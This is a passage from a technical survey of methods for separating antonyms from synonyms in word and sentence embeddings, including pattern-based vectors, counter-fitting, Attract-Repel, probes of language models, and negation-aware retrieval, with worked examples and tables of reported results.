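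The contexts of antonyms do differ, as Scheible and colleagues conclude, but not by much. Even the best of several classifiers and measures got nearly a third of the pairs wrong. Mohammad and colleagues had found that English opposites were on average closer than synonyms. But their measure used grammatical links, and an adjective's main link is to the noun it describes. Nouns were the least informative context words in the German test, so the two results may be compatible.

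### Patterns such as "X and Y"

Some phrases signal opposition more directly. In 2003, Lin and colleagues used the patterns "from X to Y" and "either X or Y" to remove antonyms from lists of similar words, and reached an F-score of 90.5% on 80 pairs of synonyms and 80 of antonyms. But they chose frequent words, which are more likely to appear in these patterns. Mohammad and colleagues later found that the two patterns covered few word pairs.

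Schwartz, Reichart and Rappoport (2015), in *Symmetric Pattern Based Word Embeddings for Improved Word Similarity Prediction*, built entire vectors from patterns. A symmetric pattern is a phrase with two open slots whose words can trade places, such as "X and Y", since people write both "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats". "X of Y" is not symmetric, because "point of view" does not become "view of point". An algorithm searched for frequent phrases with two slots and kept those in which at least 15% of the word pairs occurred in both orders. This gave eleven patterns, including "X as well as Y", "X rather than Y" and the two that Lin and colleagues had used.

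Each cell of the matrix shows how strongly two words occur together in these patterns, as a positive PMI. To separate antonyms, the researchers made one matrix $M^{\mathrm{AP}}$ from the two patterns that suggest opposition and another, $M^{\mathrm{SP}}$, from the other nine, and subtracted:

$$M=M^{\mathrm{SP}}-\beta\,M^{\mathrm{AP}}$$

They usually set $\beta$ to 7 or 10. The subtraction puts a large negative number in the row of *hot* under the column *cold*. That lowers the cosine of the two words only if the row of *cold* has a positive number in the same column, but *cold* seldom occurs in a pattern with itself. The positive number probably comes from a later step, in which the program fills in the many zeros by adding to each row the rows of about 250 neighbouring words. A neighbour of *cold* such as *wet* will have a positive number in the *cold* column from "cold and wet".

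Schwartz and colleagues trained these vectors and several others on 8 billion words and compared them on SimLex-999:

| Vectors | All pairs | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.462 | 0.604 | 0.501 | 0.307 |
| Dependency contexts | 0.436 | 0.540 | 0.449 | 0.376 |
| Patterns, with subtraction | 0.517 | 0.663 | 0.497 | 0.578 |

Without the subtraction, the pattern vectors scored 0.434, below skip-gram, so their lead depends on how they treat antonyms. People rated *receive* and *send* among the least similar tenth of the pairs. The model ranked them in the second most similar tenth without the subtraction and in the least similar tenth with it. The researchers tuned $\beta$ on a quarter of the SimLex pairs and tested on the rest, so the model had some help from human ratings, but it needed no dictionary. Their next paper, *Symmetric Patterns and Coordinations*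 (Schwartz, Reichart and Rappoport, 2016), again applies pattern contexts to verbs and adjectives.

If skip-gram vectors had a direction that leads from a word to its opposite, *stupid* minus *smart* plus *life* would land near *death*. In a test of 200 such analogies, this worked for 3.5%, compared with an average of 56% for ordinary analogies. A program therefore can't reverse a word's meaning by adding one fixed vector, and has to learn opposites pair by pair.

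### Adding a dictionary to SGNS

Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) collected 363,309 synonym pairs and 38,423 antonym pairs from WordNet and the online dictionary Wordnik for *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*.

They first used the pairs to reweight count vectors. The word *conception* occurs with *formal* and its synonyms but not with *informal*, so it gets a high weight in the row for *formal*. *Rumor* occurs only with *informal* and its synonyms and gets a negative weight, while *issue* occurs with both groups and gets a weight near zero. Scheible and colleagues did the same thing by choosing verbs instead of using a dictionary. The drawback of using a dictionary is that a word with no listed synonyms or antonyms gets a row of zeros.

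Their second model adds the pairs to the SGNS objective, so that such a word still receives ordinary training. For each word $w$ and context $c$, let $S_c(w)$ be the synonyms of $w$ that also occur with $c$, and $A_c(w)$ the antonyms that do. Training maximises

$$\sum_{w}\sum_{c}\Big[\mathrm{SGNS}(w,c)+\frac{1}{|S_c(w)|}\sum_{u\in S_c(w)}\cos(w,u)-\frac{1}{|A_c(w)|}\sum_{v\in A_c(w)}\cos(w,v)\Big]$$

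where $\mathrm{SGNS}(w,c)$ stands for the usual terms for that word and context. (The published formula has the antonym set in both sums, which must be a misprint.) The added terms reward a high cosine with synonyms and a low one with antonyms. They apply again for every context that two words share, so the training pushes hardest on antonyms that occur in nearly the same contexts, which are the ones that ordinary SGNS places closest together.

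To test the result, the researchers ranked 2,100 word pairs, half synonyms and half antonyms, by cosine similarity. Each score below is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random synonym pair ranks above a random antonym pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Vectors | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGNS | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| SGNS with synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

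Plain SGNS is somewhat better than guessing at telling synonyms from antonyms, as are the German verb vectors. The dictionary helps most with adjectives, where opposites are easiest to list, and least with nouns. It raised the score on SimLex-999 from 0.38 to 0.59. Nguyen and colleagues do not report removing the test pairs from the dictionary, so some of the improvement may come from memorizing those pairs.

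### Moving finished vectors

Retraining on 14.5 billion words, as Nguyen and colleagues did, is expensive. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues introduced a cheaper method called retrofitting, which takes finished vectors and moves listed synonyms closer together. It has no way to use antonyms. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, added one. With $d(x,y)=1-\cos(x,y)$ as the distance between two words, and a prime marking vectors after the change, counter-fitting minimises the sum of three costs:

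$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A}\max\big(0,\,1-d(u',w')\big)$$

$$\sum_{(u,w)\in S}d(u',w')$$

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\max\big(0,\,d(i',j')-d(i,j)\big)$$

The antonym loss pushes the words in each pair from the antonym list $A$ apart until their vectors are at right angles. The synonym loss pulls the words in each pair from the synonym list $S$ together. The preservation loss keeps the words in $N(i)$, which were originally within 0.2 of word $i$, from drifting away from it. The three losses have equal weight, and a run takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

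Suppose *hot* is $(1,0)$ and *cold* is $(0.6,0.8)$. Both vectors have length 1, their cosine is 0.6 and their distance is 0.4, so the antonym cost is 0.6. To lower it, the program moves each vector against the gradient of the cosine, which for vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1 with cosine $s$ is $b-sa$ for $a$ and $a-sb$ for $b$. With a step size of 0.25, the update is

$$\text{hot}'=(1,0)-0.25\,(0,\,0.8)=(1,\,-0.2)$$

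$$\text{cold}'=(0.6,0.8)-0.25\,(0.64,\,-0.48)=(0.44,\,0.92)$$

and the cosine falls from 0.60 to 0.25. Now suppose that *scalding* is at $(0.98,0.20)$, very near the old position of *hot*. Its distance from *hot* has grown from 0.02 to 0.08, so the preservation cost is no longer zero. The next step draws the two words back together, and *scalding* moves away from *cold* even if no dictionary lists it.

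The preservation cost could also work against the antonym cost if *hot* and *cold* started within a distance of 0.2 of each other. Most antonyms are probably a little further apart than that. In the skip-gram vectors of Schwartz and colleagues, for example, *accept* and *reject* have a cosine of 0.73, a distance of 0.27.

Mrkšić and colleagues applied counter-fitting to 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. Before counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of *east* were *west*, *north*, *south*, *southeast* and *northeast*. Afterwards, they included *eastward*, *eastern* and *easterly*. *Cheaper* and *inexpensive* disappeared from the neighbours of *expensive*. The correlation with SimLex-999 rose from 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 for retrofitting. Using only antonyms from WordNet raised it to 0.52, while using only synonyms from PPDB, a paraphrase database, raised it to just 0.46. Much of GloVe's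 low score on SimLex-999 must therefore come from antonyms.

Neither list covers words that are related only by topic, and such words can end up among a word's neighbours after training. Before training, the neighbours of *British* were *American*, *Australian*, *Britain*, *European* and *England*. Afterwards they were *Brits*, *London*, *BBC*, *UK* and *Britain*. The antonym list included word pairs that PPDB marks as excluding each other, which probably pushed the other nationalities away, and *London* and *BBC* took their places. This makes the neighbours less useful to someone looking for co-hyponyms.

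### How much comes from the dictionary

The best-known successor to counter-fitting is Attract-Repel, which Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*. Counter-fitting moves a listed pair without regard to other words, whereas Attract-Repel works on small batches of pairs and compares the words within each batch. It pulls two synonyms together until each is closer to the other, by a set margin, than to any other word in the batch. It pushes two antonyms apart until each is at least as far from the other as from the most distant other word in the batch. Another term in the training objective pulls every vector back towards its original position.

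The original GloVe vectors scored 0.32 on a version of SimLex-999 with new ratings. Starting from those vectors and using the same lists, counter-fitting scored 0.50 and Attract-Repel scored 0.65. When the researchers replaced the GloVe vectors with random numbers, the score was 0.01 before Attract-Repel and 0.54 after it. Vectors trained on the lists alone thus rank the SimLex pairs much better than the original GloVe vectors do, and starting from GloVe adds only another 0.11.

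Counter-fitting reached a higher score, 0.74 on the original SimLex-999, when it started from the Paragram-SL999 vectors, but Mrkšić and colleagues warn that those vectors had been tuned on SimLex-999 itself.

### Words missing from the dictionary

Ponti, Vulić and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Propagation and Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer of Word Vector Specialization*, measured how much Attract-Repel depends on having the test words in its lists. They used over a million pairs of synonyms and 380,873 pairs of antonyms from WordNet and Roget's Thesaurus. These lists contain 99.2% of the words in SimLex-999 but only 13% to 15% of the words in the vector sets. They ran the method once with the full lists and once without any pair that contained a test word. The table gives correlations with SimLex-999.

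| Base vectors | Original | Attract-Repel, full lists | Attract-Repel, no test words | With learned mapping, no test words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.407 | 0.781 | 0.407 | 0.652 |
| SGNS, window of 2 | 0.414 | 0.778 | 0.414 | 0.581 |
| fastText | 0.383 | 0.764 | 0.383 | 0.513 |

With the full lists, all three sets score about 0.78, the level at which one human rater agrees with the average of the others. When the test words are removed from the lists, Attract-Repel doesn't change the scores, because it moves only the vectors of words in its lists. Ponti and colleagues call the test with full lists unrealistic.

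The last column shows an attempt to extend the correction to words not on the lists. In *Post-Specialisation*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on the listed words to predict each word's new vector from its old one, then applied it to all the unlisted words. Ponti and colleagues added a second network, trained to distinguish predicted vectors from real Attract-Repel ones, which makes the predictions more realistic. This raised the GloVe score only from 0.645 to 0.652.

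The mapping clearly helps, but it may not transfer much knowledge about opposites. Its only input is a word's old vector, so it can separate two unlisted antonyms only by enlarging an existing difference between their vectors. Some of the gain may also come from weakening the strongest directions in the vectors. Artetxe and colleagues raised GloVe from 0.407 to 0.515 that way without any dictionary, and the simplest linear mapping that Vulić and colleagues tried reached 0.504. Their neural network reached 0.603 with a smaller set of antonyms, so reweighting can't be the whole explanation. Scores for antonyms alone would show how much of the remaining gain comes from separating opposites, but neither paper reports them.

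Gains are smaller in applications than on SimLex-999. One program replaces difficult words with simpler synonyms, and its choices count as correct if they match those of human volunteers. With SGNS vectors, its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 64.4% with Attract-Repel and to 72.1% with the mapping of Ponti and colleagues. The mapping matters more here because the lists covered only about 60% of the words in the test. In a program that tracks what a user wants from a restaurant, accuracy with GloVe vectors rose from 79.7% to 81.7% with Attract-Repel and to 83.6% with the mapping.

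### When opposites should stay close

The right list of opposites also depends on the task. For a similar restaurant program, Mrkšić and colleagues added *Chinese* and *Indian* to the antonym list, because a user who asks for one kind of food does not want the other. But a program that sorts words into classes needs to treat opposites as similar, since, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, *big* and *small* are both adjectives of size. They also turned off their subtraction for WordSim-353, where *profit* and *loss* score 7.63 out of 10.

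Counter-fitting moves the vectors of antonyms towards a right angle to each other, and the vectors of unrelated words also tend to be at about that angle. *Cold* can then be about as far from *hot* as *comet* is, so the cosine no longer shows that *hot* and *cold* both describe temperature. Mrkšić and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect counter-fitting to improve results on relatedness.

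Recent work on whole sentences has measured this drawback. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) retrained MPNet, a model that turns a sentence into a single vector. They had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions of each of 31,000 sentences, along with two cautious versions that used words like *reportedly*. One of the negated versions used an antonym, such as "The yellow plane is grounded" for a sentence about a plane in flight. Training pulled each sentence towards its cautious versions and pushed it away from the negated ones. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

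| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Matching documents to queries that differ by a negation (NevIR) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| Classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Finding relevant documents | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Grouping texts by subject and similar features | 43.7 | 36.9 |

NevIR gives credit only if the model ranks the same two documents correctly for each of two contrasting queries. Guessing would score 25%. The original model scored lower because a model that overlooks the negation ranks the documents the same way for both queries, which is wrong for one of them. Classification improved most on sentiment, where opposites matter. Performance fell on search and grouping, which rely on association. Truong and colleagues found that more training sentences improved the handling of negation but lowered general performance, and that about 150,000 sentences gave the best balance.

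*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) avoids this trade-off by leaving the model unchanged. It learns a weight for each dimension so that a sentence is closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. It applies the weights only in tasks that involve negation and uses the original vectors for the rest, so the user has to know in advance whether a task involves negation.

Another solution is to use the vectors to find candidates and a separate classifier to reject the antonyms. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) did this for Turkish in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, because they considered the existing dictionaries too small for counter-fitting. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label about 827,000 pairs as synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms, for $65, and added 16,000 pairs from a synonym dictionary. The classifier reads both words together, so it can learn facts about a pair that their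 cosine similarity doesn't capture. Its average F-score over the three relations was 90%. Since Gemini supplied 98% of the labels, this score may reflect agreement with Gemini more than with Turkish speakers. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* recommends the same kind of classifier.

Tosun and colleagues then applied it to 1.3 billion pairs with a cosine above 0.70, drawn from 15 million terms, and kept about 520 million as synonyms. At this scale, even correct synonym pairs formed chains between unrelated words, because many words have several senses. In Turkish, a chain of plausible links leads from *hot* through *spicy* and *pain* to *depression*. To break such chains, the program adds a word to a group only if it is a synonym of more than half the members.

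## Tests on language models and text-embedding models

The Turkish chain from *hot* to *depression* runs through words with several senses, and a static embedding gives a word one vector for all its senses. A language model instead computes a new vector, called a contextual embedding, for each occurrence of a word. It starts with a fixed vector for *hot* and passes it through layers. Each layer mixes in information from other words in the passage, so *hot* ends up with one vector in "hot soup" and another in "hot temper". *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) cites an earlier finding that static embeddings explain less than 5% of the variance in the contextual vectors of BERT, a language model from 2018.

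Context could help a language model distinguish opposites. A model that processes "the ___ soup burned her tongue" has the same evidence as the people who sorted contexts for Charles and Miller. But language models also learn by predicting words from the words around them, and *hot* and *cold* still appear in the same positions in sentences.

Different ways of testing whether opposites still look alike can give quite different results for the same model. Cosine compares two whole vectors. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information, such as whether two words are opposites, from a model's internal vectors. Researchers can also ask the model directly how similar *hot* and *cold* are.

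### Cosines and probes in three language models

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, compared cosines with probes in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6, 12 and 32 layers. They took 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (*dog*, *animal*) and hyponyms (*dog*, *beagle*) from WordNet, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "A and B are connected". At each layer, they averaged the vectors of all the words in the sentence and trained a probe to name the relation from that average. The probe was a logistic regression, which takes weighted sums of the numbers in a vector. No word in the test pairs appeared in the training pairs, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words.

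The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer. With five equally common answers, guessing would score 0.20.

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hypernyms | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponyms | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

In all three models, antonyms were the easiest relation to recognise and synonyms the hardest. In Llama, the probe recognised antonyms almost perfectly, and even the average over all layers was 0.91.

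In Pythia, the cosines between starting vectors separated synonyms from antonyms modestly, but the difference vanished in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the cosines became nearly identical across relations, with only a slight difference reappearing at Llama's last layer. The cosines of these raw internal vectors hardly seem to separate anything, whereas static embeddings place antonyms close together but keep unrelated words far apart.

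The comparison is flawed because Diera and Scherp measured the cosines without the neutral sentences they used for the probes. But they also tested the Llama probe on bare word pairs. Accuracy at the best layer, averaged over the relations, fell from 0.84 to 0.74, so most of the information was still there without a sentence.

The figure of 0.98 for antonyms may still be inflated. WordNet lists many opposites that differ by a prefix, such as *able* and *unable*, and the filters that Diera and Scherp describe would not remove them. A probe could recognise such pairs by their form, even if it was not trained on those words.

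### How a small difference can matter to a probe but not to cosine

Suppose each word has only two coordinates. The first holds everything that words for temperature have in common, and the second holds the direction, positive for heat and negative for cold. Let *hot* be $(10,1)$, *scalding* $(10,3)$ and *cold* $(10,-1)$. Then

$$\cos(\text{hot},\text{scalding})=\frac{100+3}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{109}}\approx 0.982$$

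$$\cos(\text{hot},\text{cold})=\frac{100-1}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}}\approx 0.980$$

The two cosines are almost equal because the first coordinate contributes 100 to both dot products. A probe learns a weight for each coordinate. With a weight of 0 on the first and 1 on the second, its output is 1 for *hot*, 3 for *scalding* and −1 for *cold*, so the sign separates heat from cold. The example also suggests why, as Tosun and colleagues report, raising the cosine threshold often fails to keep opposites out of groups of synonyms.

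Recognising that two words are opposites also requires comparing their signs. Luisto (2026) tried this in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* with word2vec, GloVe, BERT's starting vectors and two text-embedding models from OpenAI. (A text-embedding model is a language model that turns a whole text into one vector, mostly for search.) Synonym and antonym pairs had similar distributions of cosines. Luisto then subtracted one word's vector from the other's and trained classifiers on the difference. Logistic regression scored between 47% and 52%, no better than guessing. On words not in the training data, a small neural network scored 65% with word2vec and 85% with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

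A single direction may still separate opposites even though logistic regression fails. In the example, the difference is $(0,-2)$ from *hot* to *cold* and $(0,2)$ from *cold* to *hot*. Any straight boundary with both points on the same side also has their midpoint, $(0,0)$, on that side, and $(0,0)$ is the difference between two perfect synonyms. If the pairs come in arbitrary order, logistic regression must therefore fail even when all antonyms differ along one axis.

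A better reason to doubt a single axis of opposition is that *hot* and *cold* differ in temperature, while *big* and *small* differ in size. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) therefore looks for a separate axis within each cluster of related words. The probes in Llama were also linear, but their input vectors came from a sentence containing both words, after the model's layers had combined information about the two.

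### What a probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that information about opposites is present, but not that the model uses it to choose its next word. To get closer to cause and effect, Diera and Scherp changed the internal vectors using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few out of many thousands of features. For Llama, they selected the 256 features with the largest weights in the probe for each relation. Adding the antonym features to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe labelled as antonyms by 79 percentage points. Removing them from antonym pairs made the probe lose the correct label for 62% of all antonym pairs. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect.

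These large effects are on the probe's predictions, and the researchers make no claim about the words the model produces. They changed the features that most influenced those predictions, so it is not surprising that the predictions changed. A more informative experiment would remove the antonym features and check whether Llama could still complete "the opposite of hot is". In GPT-2, the effects on the probe were small (3 points for adding the features and 13% for removing them).

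### Prompts around single words

Developers train text-embedding models mostly on sentences, but people also use them for single words. Ranjan tested seven of these models on the similarity list SimLex-999 and the association lists WordSim-353 and MEN. Each model embedded the bare words and seven variants, three that only added spaces and four that added a prompt, such as "meaning: dog" or "Represent the semantic concept: dog". The table gives the correlation with human ratings for the bare words and for the best variant.

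| Model | SimLex, bare | SimLex, best | WordSim, bare | WordSim, best | MEN, bare | MEN, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed-english-v3.0 (Cohere) | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.749 | 0.759 |
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 0.502 | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.739 | 0.836 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.566 | 0.654 | 0.723 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.855 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.568 | 0.650 | 0.723 | 0.805 | 0.738 | 0.819 |
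| voyage-3 | −0.071 | 0.587 | −0.078 | 0.715 | 0.096 | 0.826 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.536 | 0.576 | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.286 | 0.567 | 0.356 | 0.542 | 0.439 | 0.708 |

Voyage-3 failed completely on bare words but did well with a prompt. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with about 8 billion parameters, did far worse on bare words than all-mpnet-base-v2, with 110 million. One likely reason is that a single word is unusual input for a model trained on sentences. Some models also encode a word differently when a space comes before it. Adding a leading space lowered the WordSim score of text-embedding-3-large from 0.723 to 0.551.

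A prompt works as a setting because the model computes its vector from the whole text, including the prompt. An engineer has to choose the context window before training, but can choose a prompt each time the model runs. A wider word2vec window usually shifts the vectors towards association, while the effect of a prompt varies by model. With Cohere's model, "Represent the semantic concept" raised the SimLex score from 0.600 to 0.692 and lowered the WordSim score from 0.715 to 0.649, a shift towards similarity. The same prompt raised all three scores with text-embedding-3-large and lowered all three with all-mpnet-base-v2.

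Ranjan found the largest gains on SimLex-999 and suggests that prompts help models tell synonyms from words that are merely associated. The evidence for this is weak. Without the two models that did badly on bare words, the average gain was 0.09 on SimLex-999 and 0.06 on each of the other two lists. BGE gained about 0.08 on all three. Choosing the best variant on the same pairs used for scoring also inflates the gains a little.

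Even so, 0.692 is well above the 0.48 that Ranjan gives for the best static vectors without a lexical database, though below the 0.78 agreement between one human rater and the others. Part of the lead over static vectors may come from the training data. Developers train some open models on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as agreeing or contradicting, and such pairs are more like a list of synonyms and antonyms than like plain text. Ranjan does not report scores for antonyms alone, so it is unclear whether a prompt moves antonyms such as *hot* and *cold* apart or only associated words such as *coffee* and *cup*.

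### Separate scores for similarity and relatedness

A single cosine score cannot show that two words are strongly associated but not similar. In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each word pair two scores. By their definitions, similar words belong to the same kind, while related words play different roles in the same situation, as *doctor* and *hospital* do. They had three language models rate 71,346 pairs on both scales, averaged the ratings, and trained a neural network to predict the averages from text-embedding-3-large vectors and WordNet.

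Xiao and colleagues' instructions to the language models include example scores. *Hot* and *cold* have 0.10 for similarity and 0.35 for relatedness, while *big* and *large* have 0.95 and 0.10. The researchers wrote these numbers to show the models how to use the scales, so they are not findings. If the trained network gives opposites a low similarity, that results from the researchers' decision to score them that way.

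The measured results come from a separate list of 659 pairs that people had rated on both scales:

| Method | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of BERT vectors | 0.229 | 0.239 |
| Cosine of text-embedding-3-large vectors | 0.347 | 0.182 |
| Trained network | 0.667 | 0.506 |
| Three language models, asked directly | 0.892 | 0.880 |

The last row uses Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, and the others use Spearman correlation, but this difference can hardly explain so large a gap. The example scores were not essential, since one of the models still reached 0.869 and 0.809 when given only definitions. The ratings have been public since 2016, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. Still, language models can evidently express the distinction between similarity and association, which the cosine between embeddings largely fails to capture.

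Xiao and colleagues used the trained network to compare 17 topic models, which find groups of related words in a collection of documents. They ran the models on nine collections and scored every pair of words in each topic's top ten. On Reuters news, a model that relies on words occurring in the same documents produced the topic *dollar*, *rate*, *exchange*, *currency*, *market*. A model that clusters BERT vectors produced *rise*, *increase*, *fall*, *decline*, *drop*. The words in the first topic share a subject, while the second mixes synonyms with their opposites, as Sahlgren's distinction between occurring together and sharing neighbours predicts.

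Which kind of topic was better depended on the task. The model with the *dollar* topic put the right category among its first three guesses for 59% of Reuters documents, against 41% for the model that clusters BERT vectors. But when Xiao and colleagues searched with pairs of synonyms, such as *increase* and *rise*, the overlap between the two sets of results was 0.23 for the first model and 0.76 for the second. Across models and collections, the difference between the similarity and relatedness scores predicted performance on all three tasks, which neither score did alone. However, the synonym task includes no antonyms, so it would not penalize a model that returned the same documents for *rise* and *fall*.

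### Searching for one side of a claim

Search engines built on text-embedding models compute a vector for the query and each document, then rank the documents by cosine similarity or a similar measure. A document that denies a claim has almost the same subject and vocabulary as one that supports it, so the two can easily get similar ranks.

In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) compared antonyms directly with negation. They took English texts with translations into more than 275 languages and changed one element of the English meaning, for example by adding *not* or replacing *good* with *bad*. A model is right if it places the translation closer to the original English than to the altered version, so guessing would score 50%. Negation was the easiest change to detect in all three collections of texts. Antonyms were harder, about as hard as swapping who did what to whom. This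 may be because *not* adds something to a text, while *bad* replaces a word that has nearly the same vector.

No model was perfect, and larger models did not always score higher. LaBSE, a fairly small model trained to match translations, averaged 0.879 across the types of change and the three collections, compared with 0.801 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs, where one changed word is a smaller part of the text. The test may also be easier than it looks, because the program generates the altered sentence from scratch, which can change other wording and move the sentence further from the translation.

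In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited documents so that they contradicted a claim they had supported. In one document, a child's white blood cell count returned to normal in the original but stayed elevated in the edited version. When an edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two recent embedding models did so in 58% and 56% of pairs. Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that the embedding models cannot reliably tell the versions apart. But the queries don't take a side on their topic, so there is no clear reason to prefer the original. BM25 doesn't represent negation either, and its scores probably differ because the edits change words that match the query.

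NevIR, which Truong and colleagues also used, avoids this problem because each query fits only one passage of a pair. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, combined embedding scores with keyword scores and got both queries right for only 11% of 1,363 pairs, which is worse than guessing. They then had other models read the query and each of its 20 top-scoring passages together as one text and score the match. This raised the result to 43% with BGE, a model made for such scoring, and to 59% with the language model Qwen3-14B. Many of the remaining errors arose because Qwen gave both passages the same grade, so the original scores broke the tie.

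Training on NevIR narrows the gap but does not close it. In *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), models that embed the query and the passage separately reached about 50% after training, and models that process them together reached about 75%. Processing them together is slow because the model has to run again for every passage. It is therefore practical only for a short list from a first search, and it cannot recover a relevant passage that the first search missed.

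Experiments with images and sounds suggest that separate vectors contain some information about negation. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a description of a sound moved its vector only 30% as far as replacing the sound with another. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding *not* to the name of a thing moves its vector in a fairly consistent direction, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the shifts for different things. The paper attributes the failure to handle negation to the scoring, not the vector. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found such a direction in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Moving queries along that direction improved CLIP's handling of negation without retraining.

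Medical search often needs evidence both for and against a claim. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, tested systems for finding studies that contradict a given claim. They scored each system by one divided by the rank of the first correct document, averaged over claims. An elaborate system based on embeddings scored 0.023, and one that began with keyword search scored 0.750. The better system also kept only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of" and passed them to a classifier trained to recognise contradictions, so keywords alone do not explain the difference. That filter would miss a study that contradicts a claim with an antonym, such as one reporting that a drug lowers blood pressure when the claim is that it raises it.
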